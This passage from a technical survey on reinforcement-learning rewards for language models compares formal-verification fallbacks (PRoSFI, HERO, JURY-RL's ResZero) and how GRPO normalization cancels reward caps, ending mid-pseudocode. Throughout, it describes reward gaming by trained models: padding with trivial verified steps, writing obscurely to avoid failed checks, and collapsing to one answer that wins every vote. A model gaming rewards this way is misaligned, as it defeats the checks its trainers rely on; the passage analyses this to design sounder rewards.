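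The ablations are better evidence of which parts of a response should get credit. Spreading each argument's advantage over the whole response lowered accuracy to 90.76%, and swapping the advantages of the "true" and "false" arguments lowered it to 72.75%. A pipeline that can translate only part of a solution should therefore be careful about rewarding or penalizing the rest based on that part's verdict.

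### Fixed tiers: PRoSFI

PRoSFI, the method in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, uses four tiers:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Correct format, wrong answer | 0.1 |
| Bad format or other failure | 0 |

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 problems from ProverQA, a synthetic collection of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives its premises in both English and formal logic, so the question does not need to be translated. The model writes its reasoning in prose, then lists small steps, each with a formal conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and a rule of inference. Software turns each step into a separate problem for a prover, so the model never writes a formal proof.

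The main measure is soundness, the share of responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the reasoning. "Extra" is a set of 128 harder puzzles outside the training distribution.

| Training reward | Hard: answers | Hard: soundness | Extra: answers | Extra: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
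| Tiers, with full Lean proofs | 92.29% | 33.11% | 83.15% | 10.45% |
| Tiers, with structured steps (PRoSFI) | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

On the hard set, soundness more than tripled while answer accuracy barely changed. Soundness also rose on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. With eight characters, one more than in training, it increased from 47.94% to 80.94%.

The soundness figures depend on the rating model. The researchers checked its ratings by hand on ten responses from the answer-only run and ten from PRoSFI. They agreed with all ten answer-only ratings and found the model slightly too strict on two of the PRoSFI responses. Twenty responses are too few to measure its error rate, but even a fairly high error rate would not erase a gap of 54 points.

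The middle row of the table is a failed baseline that kept the same tiers but asked the model to write complete Lean proofs after its prose. The model earned full reward on only 13.77% of the hard puzzles and 4.35% of the extra ones. The proofs that compiled were often a single line calling one of Lean's general-purpose tactics, which shows little about whether the prose was sound. According to the paper's text, accuracy and soundness were both lower than in the answer-only run, but its results show this only on the extra puzzles. On the hard set, accuracy was slightly higher and soundness was 11 points higher.

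GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the tiers worked for one output format and not for the other. Suppose six of eight responses have the right answer but none has every step verified. The six earn 0.3 and the other two earn 0.1, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the reward were for the answer alone. If one of the six gets every step verified, its advantage is +2.51, the other five correct responses fall to −0.14, and the wrong ones get −0.90. GRPO therefore encourages responses in the 0.3 tier when no response in the group is fully verified, and discourages them when one is.

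Full verification was too rare for this to happen often in the Lean baseline. If every puzzle had the same success rate, 31% of groups on the hard set and 70% on the extra set would contain no fully verified response. The actual shares are higher because puzzles differ in difficulty.

Scoring unverified responses lower is reasonable in PRoSFI because the premises are already formal and an unverified step is usually faulty. In a pipeline that has to translate mathematics, the same rule would lower the scores of correct solutions that failed to translate.

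The 0.3 tier also requires an answer key, because PRoSFI's reward function compares the model's last step with the known answer before assigning partial credit. A written proof has no such answer, so only a judge could decide which unverified proofs deserve 0.3, and the judge's errors would lead to incorrect rewards.

Another way to give partial credit is to reward the fraction of steps that pass verification. *Logic-Verified GRPO* does this by checking each step with Z3, an automatic logic solver. When used to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this reward and the ordinary GRPO variant both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and the main benefit of grading by step was better-calibrated confidence. Proportional credit would reduce the penalty for a single untranslatable step, but a model could raise its score by padding. For example, if three of five steps pass, adding five trivial steps that also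 pass raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.8.

### Bands: HERO

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) presents HERO, the most thorough test of bands. HERO's formal score comes from a rule-based program that compares the final answer with an answer key. The program does not check Lean proofs, but it fails in a similar way, because it rejects some correct answers in unusual formats. The informal score comes from AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model trained to give better mathematical solutions higher scores.

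HERO's first step, called stratified normalization, splits a group into the answers that the program accepted and those it rejected. It then rescales the reward-model scores within each part:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{rejected} \\[2ex] 1-\beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon} & \text{accepted,} \end{cases}$$

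where $s$ is the raw score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the same part. Suppose the three accepted answers have raw scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the five rejected ones have −3, −1, 0, 1 and 5. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the accepted answers earn 0.95, 1.00 and 1.05, and the rejected ones run from −0.05 to 0.05. The rejected answer with a score of 5 stays well below every accepted answer. An equal-weight sum of the raw scores would give it 2.5 and the weakest accepted answer only 1.5.

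The second step, variance-aware weighting, multiplies every reward in the group by

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}} ,$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the group's reward-model scores and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average over training. The purpose is to emphasize problems on which the attempts differ a lot. With limits of 0.5 and 2 and $k=5$, the defaults in the main text, an average problem gets a weight of 1.25. The appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6 instead.

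Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 problems. They classed a problem as "easy to check" if the rule-based program accepted a model-written solution and "hard to check" if it rejected the solution. The hard set therefore mixes correct answers that the program could not recognize with wrong answers, much like the inconclusive results of a Lean pipeline. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two without, which GPT-4o graded against reference answers.

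| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to check | Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | Rules only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model only | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Rules only | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model only | 55.1 | 54.0 |
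| | Rules only | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every setting. Training on the hard-to-check problems with rules alone slightly lowered accuracy on the easy-to-check benchmarks, as one might expect from a reward that gives correct answers 0. In that setting, HERO did much better than the rules but only 1.7 to 2.8 points better than the reward model alone. The reward model's results on all four easy-to-check benchmarks are identical for the second and third training sets, so the table may contain an error.

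A weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, showed a similar pattern. After training with HERO on the hard-to-check problems, it averaged 41.0 on the easy-to-check tests and 34.6 on the hard-to-check ones, compared with 34.6 and 27.8 after training with rules alone.

Tao and colleagues tested the bands against naive mixing by training on weighted sums of the rule-based verdict and the reward-model score. The hard-test column in this comparison appears to cover only HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks, since HERO's 73.2 matches its score there, not its average of 66.3 across both.

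| Reward | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Sum, 10% rules | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, 50% rules | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, 90% rules | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The weighted sums did not really improve on rules alone. This is surprising for the version that gave the rules 90% of the weight, because with scores between 0 and 1 it would also keep accepted answers far above rejected ones. The scale of the reward model's scores may explain the result. In a run that used only the reward model, its average raw score rose above 40. If raw scores entered the sum directly, a 10-point lead would add 1.0 at a weight of 10%, enough to outweigh the 0.9 for a correct answer. HERO prevents this by rescaling the scores, so the comparison may be stronger evidence for bounding scores than for using bands.

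In other ablations, grading the rejected answers contributed more to the gain than grading the accepted ones. When all accepted answers received the same reward, giving rejected ones finer scores raised the easy-test average from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-test score from 62.2 to 68.4. Narrow bands of ±0.05 worked best on easily checked problems, while bands of ±0.1 or ±0.2 worked better on mixed problems. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference, raising the easy-test average from 62.0 to 62.8 and lowering the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 71.4.

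Training on the reward model alone could make accuracy collapse. When training used the hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to below 20%. By step 150, accuracy was almost zero. When training used the easy-to-check problems, accuracy settled at about 80%. The reward-model results in the main table must come from earlier checkpoints or other runs. A grader that seems safe on problems with checkable answers may therefore fail quickly on the problems where a pipeline would have to rely on it as a fallback.

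### How GRPO removes the cap

Under GRPO, a capped reward can still make correct attempts less likely, because training uses each attempt's advantage, which depends on the rewards of the whole group. In the group of eight, suppose the judge approves all three correct but untranslatable attempts and each earns 0.3. The mean reward is 0.4875 and the standard deviation is 0.414, so the advantages are +1.24 for the verified attempts, −1.18 for the wrong ones, and −0.45 for the approved ones. With a zero fallback, the approved attempts would get −0.77.

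An approved attempt gets a positive advantage only if the cap exceeds the share of verified attempts in the rest of the group. Here that share is three of five, so any cap below 0.6 is too low. As the model improves and more attempts are verified, the same cap penalizes approved attempts in more groups. Narrow bands help less than a cap of 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the three correct attempts would each get an advantage of −0.69 and the two wrong ones −0.90, even if the reward model placed the correct ones at the top of the lower band and the wrong ones at the bottom.

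The opposite problem arises when the group contains no verified attempt. Every reward is then $c$ times the judge's score, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{cJ_i - c\bar J}{c\,\mathrm{std}(J)+\varepsilon} \approx \frac{J_i-\bar J}{\mathrm{std}(J)} .$$

The cap multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation, so it cancels and leaves the advantages unchanged. If the judge approves one wrong attempt out of eight, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1, 0.3 or 0.01. *SAPD* (2026) and *Search-G1* (2026) prove general versions of this result for other training methods. The cap noticeably lowers the advantages only when the rewards are so small that their standard deviation is close to the constant $\varepsilon$.

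This happens where the judge is least supervised. When a question cannot be formalized, no attempt at it is verified, and the judge's scores alone determine the update. In a design like JURY-RL's, which calls the verifier once per problem, capped judge scores would never appear in the same group as a verified attempt, so the cap would have no effect.

If the pipeline checks each attempt separately, the model's writing style affects how often the cap disappears. In the style example, a group of eight explicit attempts has no verified member 0.5% of the time, compared with 39% for a group of eight compressed ones. Among unverified attempts, the judge approves 21% of the explicit ones and 54% of the compressed ones, so groups with no verified member push the model towards compressed writing, with no cap to limit the effect.

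Graded scores make this worse, because normalization also magnifies small differences. In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 ends up with similar advantages to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. HERO's rescaling has the same effect before normalization. If the program rejects all eight answers and their raw scores are nearly equal, the lowest still goes to the bottom of the band and the highest to the top. If the program accepts all eight, normalization gives negative advantages to the correct answers that the reward model scores lowest.

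HERO's reward model is often a good guide to such rankings. In groups with both accepted and rejected answers, the median chance that it scored a random accepted answer above a random rejected one was 0.92. But in 13.7% of these groups, the chance was between 0.4 and 0.6, roughly the level of guessing. This test cannot cover groups in which the program rejected every answer, where the reward model has the most influence, because they have no accepted answer to compare.

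HERO's variance-aware weight multiplies every reward in a group, so it also cancels out if training divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that the weight raised the easy-test average from 60.8 to 62.0 and the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2. Either their implementation does not divide by the standard deviation, or the difference has another cause, such as variation between runs.

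### Ways to keep the cap

The most direct fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone approved attempt with a reward of 0.3 then gets +0.26, while a lone verified attempt gets +0.88, which preserves the ratio the cap was meant to set between them. Alternatively, training can normalize as usual and then multiply the advantages by 0.3 in any group without a verified attempt. The weight has to be applied after normalization, because normalizing afterward would cancel it, as happens in HERO.

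Another option is to normalize the formal verdicts and the judge's scores separately, then add them, weighting the judge's scores. *GDPO* (2026) uses separate normalization for training with several rewards. A fourth is to include an artificial reward of 1 when computing the mean and standard deviation of a group without a verified attempt, which compares the judge's approvals with what a proof would have earned. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes the reverse case, adding artificial zeros to groups in which every attempt is correct.

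The table compares these remedies when one attempt in eight earns a reward. For separate normalization, it assumes that the judge approves only the verified attempt.

| Method | Lone approved attempt | Lone verified attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| No division | +0.26 | +0.88 |
| Groups without a verified attempt weighted 0.3 | +0.79 | +2.65 |
| Separate normalization, judge weighted 0.3 | +0.79 | +3.44 |
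| One artificial reward of 1 | +0.49 | +2.65 |

As a side effect, the artificial reward raises the mean reward, so the seven other attempts each get an advantage of −0.46 instead of −0.38, and the group's advantages no longer sum to zero. This mostly adds noise to the update.

Skipping the division also changes how much each problem counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ with the division and to $\sigma^2$ without it. Without the division, a problem that the model solves once in eight tries counts 44% as much as one it solves half the time, compared with 66% under ordinary GRPO, so the model learns less from rare successes on hard problems.

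Experiments on removing the division have given mixed results. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, a diagnostic run without it improved faster and reached a higher peak. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it helped when rewards were finely graded and noisy, as a judge's scores are, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

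*GDPO*, however, reports a case in which removing the division failed. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, the model produced the right format 76.33% of the time with ordinary GRPO, 0% with GRPO without the division, and 80.66% with separate normalization. A capped judge score might similarly have too little effect beside the formal reward, which is a reason to prefer separate normalization or a weight applied afterwards.

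A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This number is the same for every group, so it cannot cancel the cap within a group. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) tested this on a recommendation task with fractional rewards. One run with ordinary per-group scaling diverged after about 850 steps, while training with batch-wide scaling kept improving. But on another model, with a control on response length, per-group scaling gave better results. None of these experiments used Lean verdicts or proofs.

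Keeping the cap still leaves the approved attempts in the original group of eight with a negative advantage. Lowering the reward for attempts that were checked and failed can raise it. If those earn −1 instead of 0, the approved attempts' advantage rises from −0.45 to +0.08. However, this makes being checked riskier. With a perfect pipeline for clear writing, writing obscurely would then earn a higher expected reward for any attempt with less than a 60% chance of being correct, compared with 11% when failed attempts earn 0.

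Increasing the penalty soon stops helping, because normalization limits its effect too. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that as the penalty on one attempt in a group grows, that attempt's advantage approaches a fixed limit, and the advantages of all the others approach the same positive value. Flawed attempts that nobody caught then gain as much as correct ones, so the reward no longer distinguishes verified work from work that was merely approved.

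## Using agreement among attempts when the check is inconclusive

When a problem has a short final answer, several attempts at it often agree, and the most common answer is right more often than a typical single attempt. A pipeline can therefore use agreement when the check is inconclusive, without a second model to judge the prose.

Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust*, used agreement this way to choose answers, not to train a model. Their method, Don't Trust: Verify, sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Minerva 62B, a Google language model for mathematics. It translated each solution ten times into Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and counted the solution as verified if any translation passed. It then returned the most common answer among the verified solutions. If none passed, it used the most common answer among all 64.

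On five sets of school and competition problems, a single solution was right 42.8% of the time on average, compared with 61.5% for a plain majority vote and 65.0% for Don't Trust: Verify. Using GPT-3.5 to translate the problem statements raised the last figure to 68.2%. In one problem, a herd of one-humped dromedaries and two-humped camels has 180 heads and 304 humps, and the task is to find the number of dromedaries. The correct answer, 56, was identified by the formal check but not by the majority vote.

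### Why the same fallback is riskier in training

A wrong vote at answer time produces one wrong answer but doesn't change the model, whereas in training the vote sets the reward, so each update makes the winning answer more common. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other three are correct, the wrong ones get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a reward of this kind, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong.

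This sharpening can raise average accuracy. Suppose the model gets one problem right 60% of the time and another right 30% of the time, and one wrong answer to the second problem is more common than the right one. Sharpening takes these rates to 100% and 0%, so the average rises from 45% to 50%. Accuracy collapses when the model finds an answer that it can give without working on the problem and that wins every vote.

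Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed both stages. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched its own majority vote. When the model trained on MATH or on past AIME problems, its peak accuracy on other tests was about the same as with an answer key. When it trained on a larger set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy achieved with the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the vote-based reward jumped, and the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse. Stopping early, at a point chosen using a small labeled set, preserved the peak accuracy.

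A model trained on majority votes can reason correctly and still give the wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents two attempts at science problems by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of this training. Both worked out the correct result but gave 0 as the final answer. All the other attempts also answered 0, so each earned full reward.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that voting accuracy fell sharply on three Qwen models trained on MATH. Its proposed remedy, which kept voting accuracy stable, uses the vote on a question to label attempts at a reworded version, and vice versa. But in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the method's average score was higher than plain voting's on only one of three models.

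### When wrong votes cancel out

Wrong votes do less damage than these failures suggest if they push the model in unrelated directions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the update from majority votes with the update from an answer key, using the same attempts. For five models before training, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

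Their explanation is that one update combines many problems, and a wrong label on one problem has little effect even on the model's later answers to that problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong vote. For a large batch, the part of the update that points in a wrong direction has a size, relative to the correct update, of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}} .$$

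Here $s_e$ is the typical size of one problem's error, and $s_g$ is the typical size of its correct contribution. The term $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors align across problems, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the correct contributions. If the errors have no common direction, $\rho_e$ is zero and the errors cancel, however many there are.

A test with artificial errors supports this. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing 20% of the answer key's rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share by a single rule, choosing the longest correct attempts and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

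These results are compatible with the collapses, because answering 0 to every question is an error in the same direction on every problem. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when training returns to the same problems until their errors accumulate, as it did in the MATH runs. Their own training runs were short, but training with the answer key still worked better than training with votes. Before training, the majority vote of Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500 was right 74.7% of the time. After 20 steps, it was right 77.2% of the time with vote-based training and 84.5% with the answer key.

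Majority votes are also less reliable in the groups that need a fallback. In JURY-RL's inconclusive groups, only about 13% of majorities were correct at the start, so rewarding agreement there would mostly reward wrong answers.

### How JURY-RL uses the vote

In JURY-RL, the vote only chooses which answer Lean should check. This can solve the problem of unequal writing styles. Suppose the six correct attempts in the invented group of eight all end in the same short answer. One successful check of that answer gives each of them +0.58 and each wrong attempt −1.73, the same rewards an answer key would give. The three attempts whose prose the pipeline could not translate are not penalized for it. The method does not extend to written proofs, because they have no final answer to vote on.

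When the check is inconclusive, Chen and colleagues want a fallback that does not reward the unproved majority but still produces an update. Their rule, ResZero (short for "Residual-Zero"), sets up a second vote among the remaining attempts. Let $M$ be the attempts with the most common answer, $R$ the rest, and $\alpha = |M|/G$ the majority's share of the group. For an attempt $i$ in $R$, let $z_i$ be the share of the other attempts in $R$ that gave the same answer, and let $\bar u$ be the average of $z_i$ over $R$. The reward is

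$$r_i = \begin{cases} \alpha(z_i-\bar u) + c\alpha^2 & i \in R \\ -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & i \in M, \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant that sets the penalty on the majority.

The rewards always sum to zero. The differences $z_i - \bar u$ cancel over $R$, leaving $Gc\alpha^2 - |M|c\alpha$, which is zero because $|M| = \alpha G$.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with eight attempts that split 4, 3 and 1, and $c = 0.1$. The majority's share is 0.5. Each of the three attempts with the second answer agrees with two of the other three attempts in $R$, so $z_i = 2/3$, while the lone attempt has $z_i = 0$. The average of $z_i$ over $R$ is 0.5. The four majority attempts each receive a reward of −0.025, the three with the second answer about +0.108 each, and the lone attempt −0.225.

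Their experiments used $c = 0.01$. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages for several splits with those from rewarding the majority.

| Split of eight attempts | ResZero: most common answer | ResZero: other answers | Majority reward: most common answer | Majority reward: other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1 | −0.02 | +0.84 (three), −2.42 (one) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5, 2, 1 | −0.03 | +1.20 (two), −2.26 (one) | +0.77 | −1.29 |
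| 6, 1, 1 | −0.58 | +1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7, 1 | −0.38 | +2.65 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

When the minority answers have unequal support, the majority gets almost no penalty, and the update mainly favors the second most common answer over the rarest. When the minority answers have equal support, ResZero gives exactly the advantages of a majority reward with the signs reversed. The constant $c$ then cancels during normalization, as a cap on a judge's score does in a group with no verified attempt. With a split of 7 and 1, the single minority answer gets a reward of less than 0.01, but normalization turns it into an advantage of +2.65. The advantage would be the same for any $c$ large enough to make the $\varepsilon$ in GRPO's denominator negligible.

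Chen and colleagues intended the correction to grow with the majority's share. Under GRPO, the factor $\alpha$ doesn't have this effect, because it multiplies every reward in the group and so also cancels. Making the rewards sum to zero has no effect either, because GRPO subtracts their mean anyway. Both would matter in an algorithm that uses the raw rewards.

Results from testing different values of $c$ fit this arithmetic. With $c = 0$, the number of distinct answers per problem fell sharply during training, while every positive value tested kept it high. When the minority answers tie, any positive $c$ produces the same advantages and $c = 0$ produces none. A value of 0.1 slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because it increases the penalty on the majority in the mixed cases.

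### The comparison of four fallbacks

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH problems with four fallbacks and the same Lean check. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and includes two reference runs that did not use Lean.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, then ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
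| Lean, then zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Lean, then a random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Lean, then the majority | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Majority vote only | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

None of the four fallbacks was a language-model judge. The zero fallback has nearly the same effect as dropping the problem, because JURY-RL applies its verdict to the whole group, so all eight attempts receive zero.

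Both Qwen models collapsed when trained with the majority fallback. After training, neither solved any AIME problems, and their scores on AMC, an easier American competition, had fallen from 20.8% to 9.6% and from 22.4% to 14.8%. Both still scored above 80% on GSM8K's school math problems. Llama did not collapse and did about as well with the majority fallback as with a fallback reward of zero.

This fallback should have performed the same as the plain majority vote. Attempts with the most common answer earn 1 whether or not Lean accepts a proof, so the Lean check has no effect on the reward. Yet the scores differ by 4.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 7.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that rewarding an unverified majority speeds up collapse, but the plain vote rewards the same majorities. The gap must come from variation between runs or a difference in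 implementation.

That complicates the comparison between ResZero and zero, where the gains are 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval for each benchmark score. If the errors on the nine benchmarks are independent, these intervals imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 to 0.8 points either way in each gain, which only the first two gains exceed. The intervals appear to reflect the sampling of answers and test questions for one trained model, so another training run could differ by more. Runs that are about to collapse probably vary more than stable ones, so the gaps of 4.4 and 7.3 points likely overstate the noise here. Without repeated runs, though, an average gain of 1.3 points is only modest evidence that ResZero is better than zero.

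The case is stronger for the range of problems a model can solve. The next table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in several tries, averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, then ResZero | 59.4 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
| Lean, then zero | 48.0 | 44.3 | 61.4 |
| Answer key | 55.4 | 45.5 | 62.5 |

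ResZero beat both a reward of zero and the answer key on all three models. The largest gain was 11.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but 4.7 of those points come from solving seven more problems on AIME 2025, a small test of 30 problems.

The random fallback also produces a nonzero update when the check is inconclusive, but it scored 4.1 points below zero on average, so a nonzero update is not necessarily useful. ResZero's benefit probably comes from discouraging early agreement on one answer, which would explain why the benefit is clearer over several tries than in one.

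Chen and colleagues also trained on the benchmark problems themselves, without their answers, for 30 passes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the majority reward first raised accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC and then pushed it below the starting point, while JURY-RL kept improving. With Qwen2.5-14B, JURY-RL averaged 49.8% over five benchmarks, compared with 46.2% for the majority reward. These runs are further evidence against rewarding the majority. They do not show whether ResZero is better than a fallback reward of zero, because no run used one.

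### When the unproved majority is right

ResZero treats an unproved majority as a mistake, even though its answer may be correct. The published figures for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough estimate of how often ResZero could help or hurt. At the start of training, 7.6% of all groups had a wrong majority and at least one correct minority attempt, and 5.4% did at checkpoint 400. The table assumes that a wrong majority is equally likely to come with a correct minority attempt whether or not Lean accepted it, and that the verifier missed 12% of correct answers throughout training.

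| Inconclusive groups | Start | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer correct | 13% | 28% |
| Only a less common answer correct | 13% | 12% |
| No correct attempt | 74% | 60% |

In the first row, every minority answer is wrong, so ResZero can only favor wrong attempts. In the second row, it may favor a correct attempt, but not always. For example, in a 4, 3, 1 split, a correct answer given by only one attempt gets −2.42. Groups in the two rows are about equally common at the start, but by checkpoint 400, those in the first row are more than twice as common as those in the second. In the remaining groups, ResZero moves probability among wrong answers, which can help only indirectly, by keeping the model from settling on one of them.

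The first row overstates the harm, because a unanimous group gets no update, and correct majorities are probably unanimous more often than wrong ones. Unanimity also limits ResZero's protection against collapse, since the rule has no effect if all eight attempts answer 0.

Checking more answers helps little. Chen and colleagues sent the two or three most common answers to Lean, and accuracy on 5,000 validation problems levelled off at about 72% in every case. When the majority answer was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups contained no correct attempt.

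### Are translation failures conservative errors?

Chen and colleagues describe translation failures as conservative errors. In their view, a failure sends the group to ResZero instead of producing a false positive, so poor coverage makes the reward sparser but no less precise.

This would be true with a zero fallback, but with ResZero a failed translation can reward a wrong attempt. Suppose seven attempts give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer, and the translator cannot express the question. The wrong attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct ones get −0.38 each. A lone correct attempt would get the same +2.65 if Lean verified its answer. The verifier's 84.5% precision does not include such cases, because it covers only the answers that Lean accepted.

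The effect could build up on a question that never translates. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. About 57% of its groups of eight then contain at least one wrong attempt, and in nearly all of those the update favors the wrong answer. Repeated updates would shift the model toward the wrong answer until the two were about equally common. The penalty for drifting from the reference model and training on other problems both counteract this shift, so the model may never reach that point. But JURY-RL passes over its training problems six times and stores its verdicts. Unless it retries stored failures, the update can favor a wrong answer on every pass after the correct one fails once.

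One experiment suggests that training can tolerate many penalties on correct majorities, at least on MATH problems. Chen and colleagues also trained with a single proof attempt per answer, which confirmed only about 30% of correct answers. If half of all majorities were correct and 85% of accepted answers were right, roughly 43% of inconclusive groups would then have had a correct majority at the start of training. Yet validation accuracy ended up about the same as with sixteen attempts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the verifier's precision matters more than how many correct answers it confirms.

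The experiment is weaker evidence about failed translations because it changed only the proof search. Translation failures cluster in certain subjects, so wrongly penalized answers would cluster there too. According to Wilson and colleagues, errors in the same direction do not cancel, however large the batch. Nobody has measured whether ResZero's errors cancel.

Under any fallback, an unfaithful translation that passes every check rewards every attempt that gave the wrong answer and penalizes any correct minority, just as a majority vote would, so the error is not conservative. Precision stayed at about 85% however many proof attempts the verifier made. The accepted wrong answers had passed the pipeline's translation checks, although Chen and colleagues write, in a case study comparing Lean with a judge, that a Lean proof has no false positives once the translation has passed those checks.

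Don't Trust: Verify checks for formal statements whose assumptions contradict each other, as when a translator requires $x$ to be both positive and negative. Any conclusion can be proved from such assumptions, so the method replaces the statement's conclusion with "False", runs the prover on the result, and rejects the statement if the proof succeeds. Removing this filter lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points on three subjects from MATH. The filter cannot catch every translation error. Zhou and colleagues give the example of $1-2+3$, which equals 3 in Isabelle if the translator declares the numbers to be natural numbers, because $1-2$ then becomes 0.

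*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines a test for contradictory assumptions with numerical checks, which compare values from the formal statement with those from the original. These checks found errors that every language-model judge in the experiments had missed, though they work only on complete proofs or on theorems with values to compute. Adding them to a pipeline like JURY-RL should reduce false positives. It would also make some accepted answers inconclusive, including correct answers with faulty translations, and ResZero would then penalize the attempts that gave those answers.

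## Choosing the rule by the cause of failure, and auditing it during training

The best fallback depends on why the attempt failed. For example, leaving an attempt out of training does little harm after a server crash, but it gives the model an incentive to write obscurely if the model's own writing caused the failure. A pipeline that records why each attempt failed can apply a different rule to each cause.

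Some systems already record causes of failure. *EULER* (2026), a multi-agent system for mathematical discovery, has separate codes for environment errors, such as missing dependencies, insufficient memory and version conflicts. Its categories of mathematical feedback include missing assumptions, type conflicts and counterexamples. The workflow in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) labels each theorem as proved, faithful but open, or needing review of its statement. A training pipeline would count both unproved labels as inconclusive, but "faithful but open" suggests a problem in the proof search and "needs review" suggests one in the translation. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) has its translator fix the code after a syntax error and revise the statement after a failed check of meaning. The verifier that Chen and colleagues built for JURY-RL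 could also log causes, since its stages run separately.

### A routing procedure

The procedure below combines the evidence in earlier sections, but it is not a published or tested method. It assumes a pipeline that translates each attempt's own argument.

```
ONCE PER PROBLEM, before training
    translate the question, with a few rounds of repair
    translate several test solutions not written by the model in training
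    if the question and at least one test solution pass every check:
        mark the problem INSIDE formal reach; store the Lean statement
    else:
        mark the problem OUTSIDE formal reach

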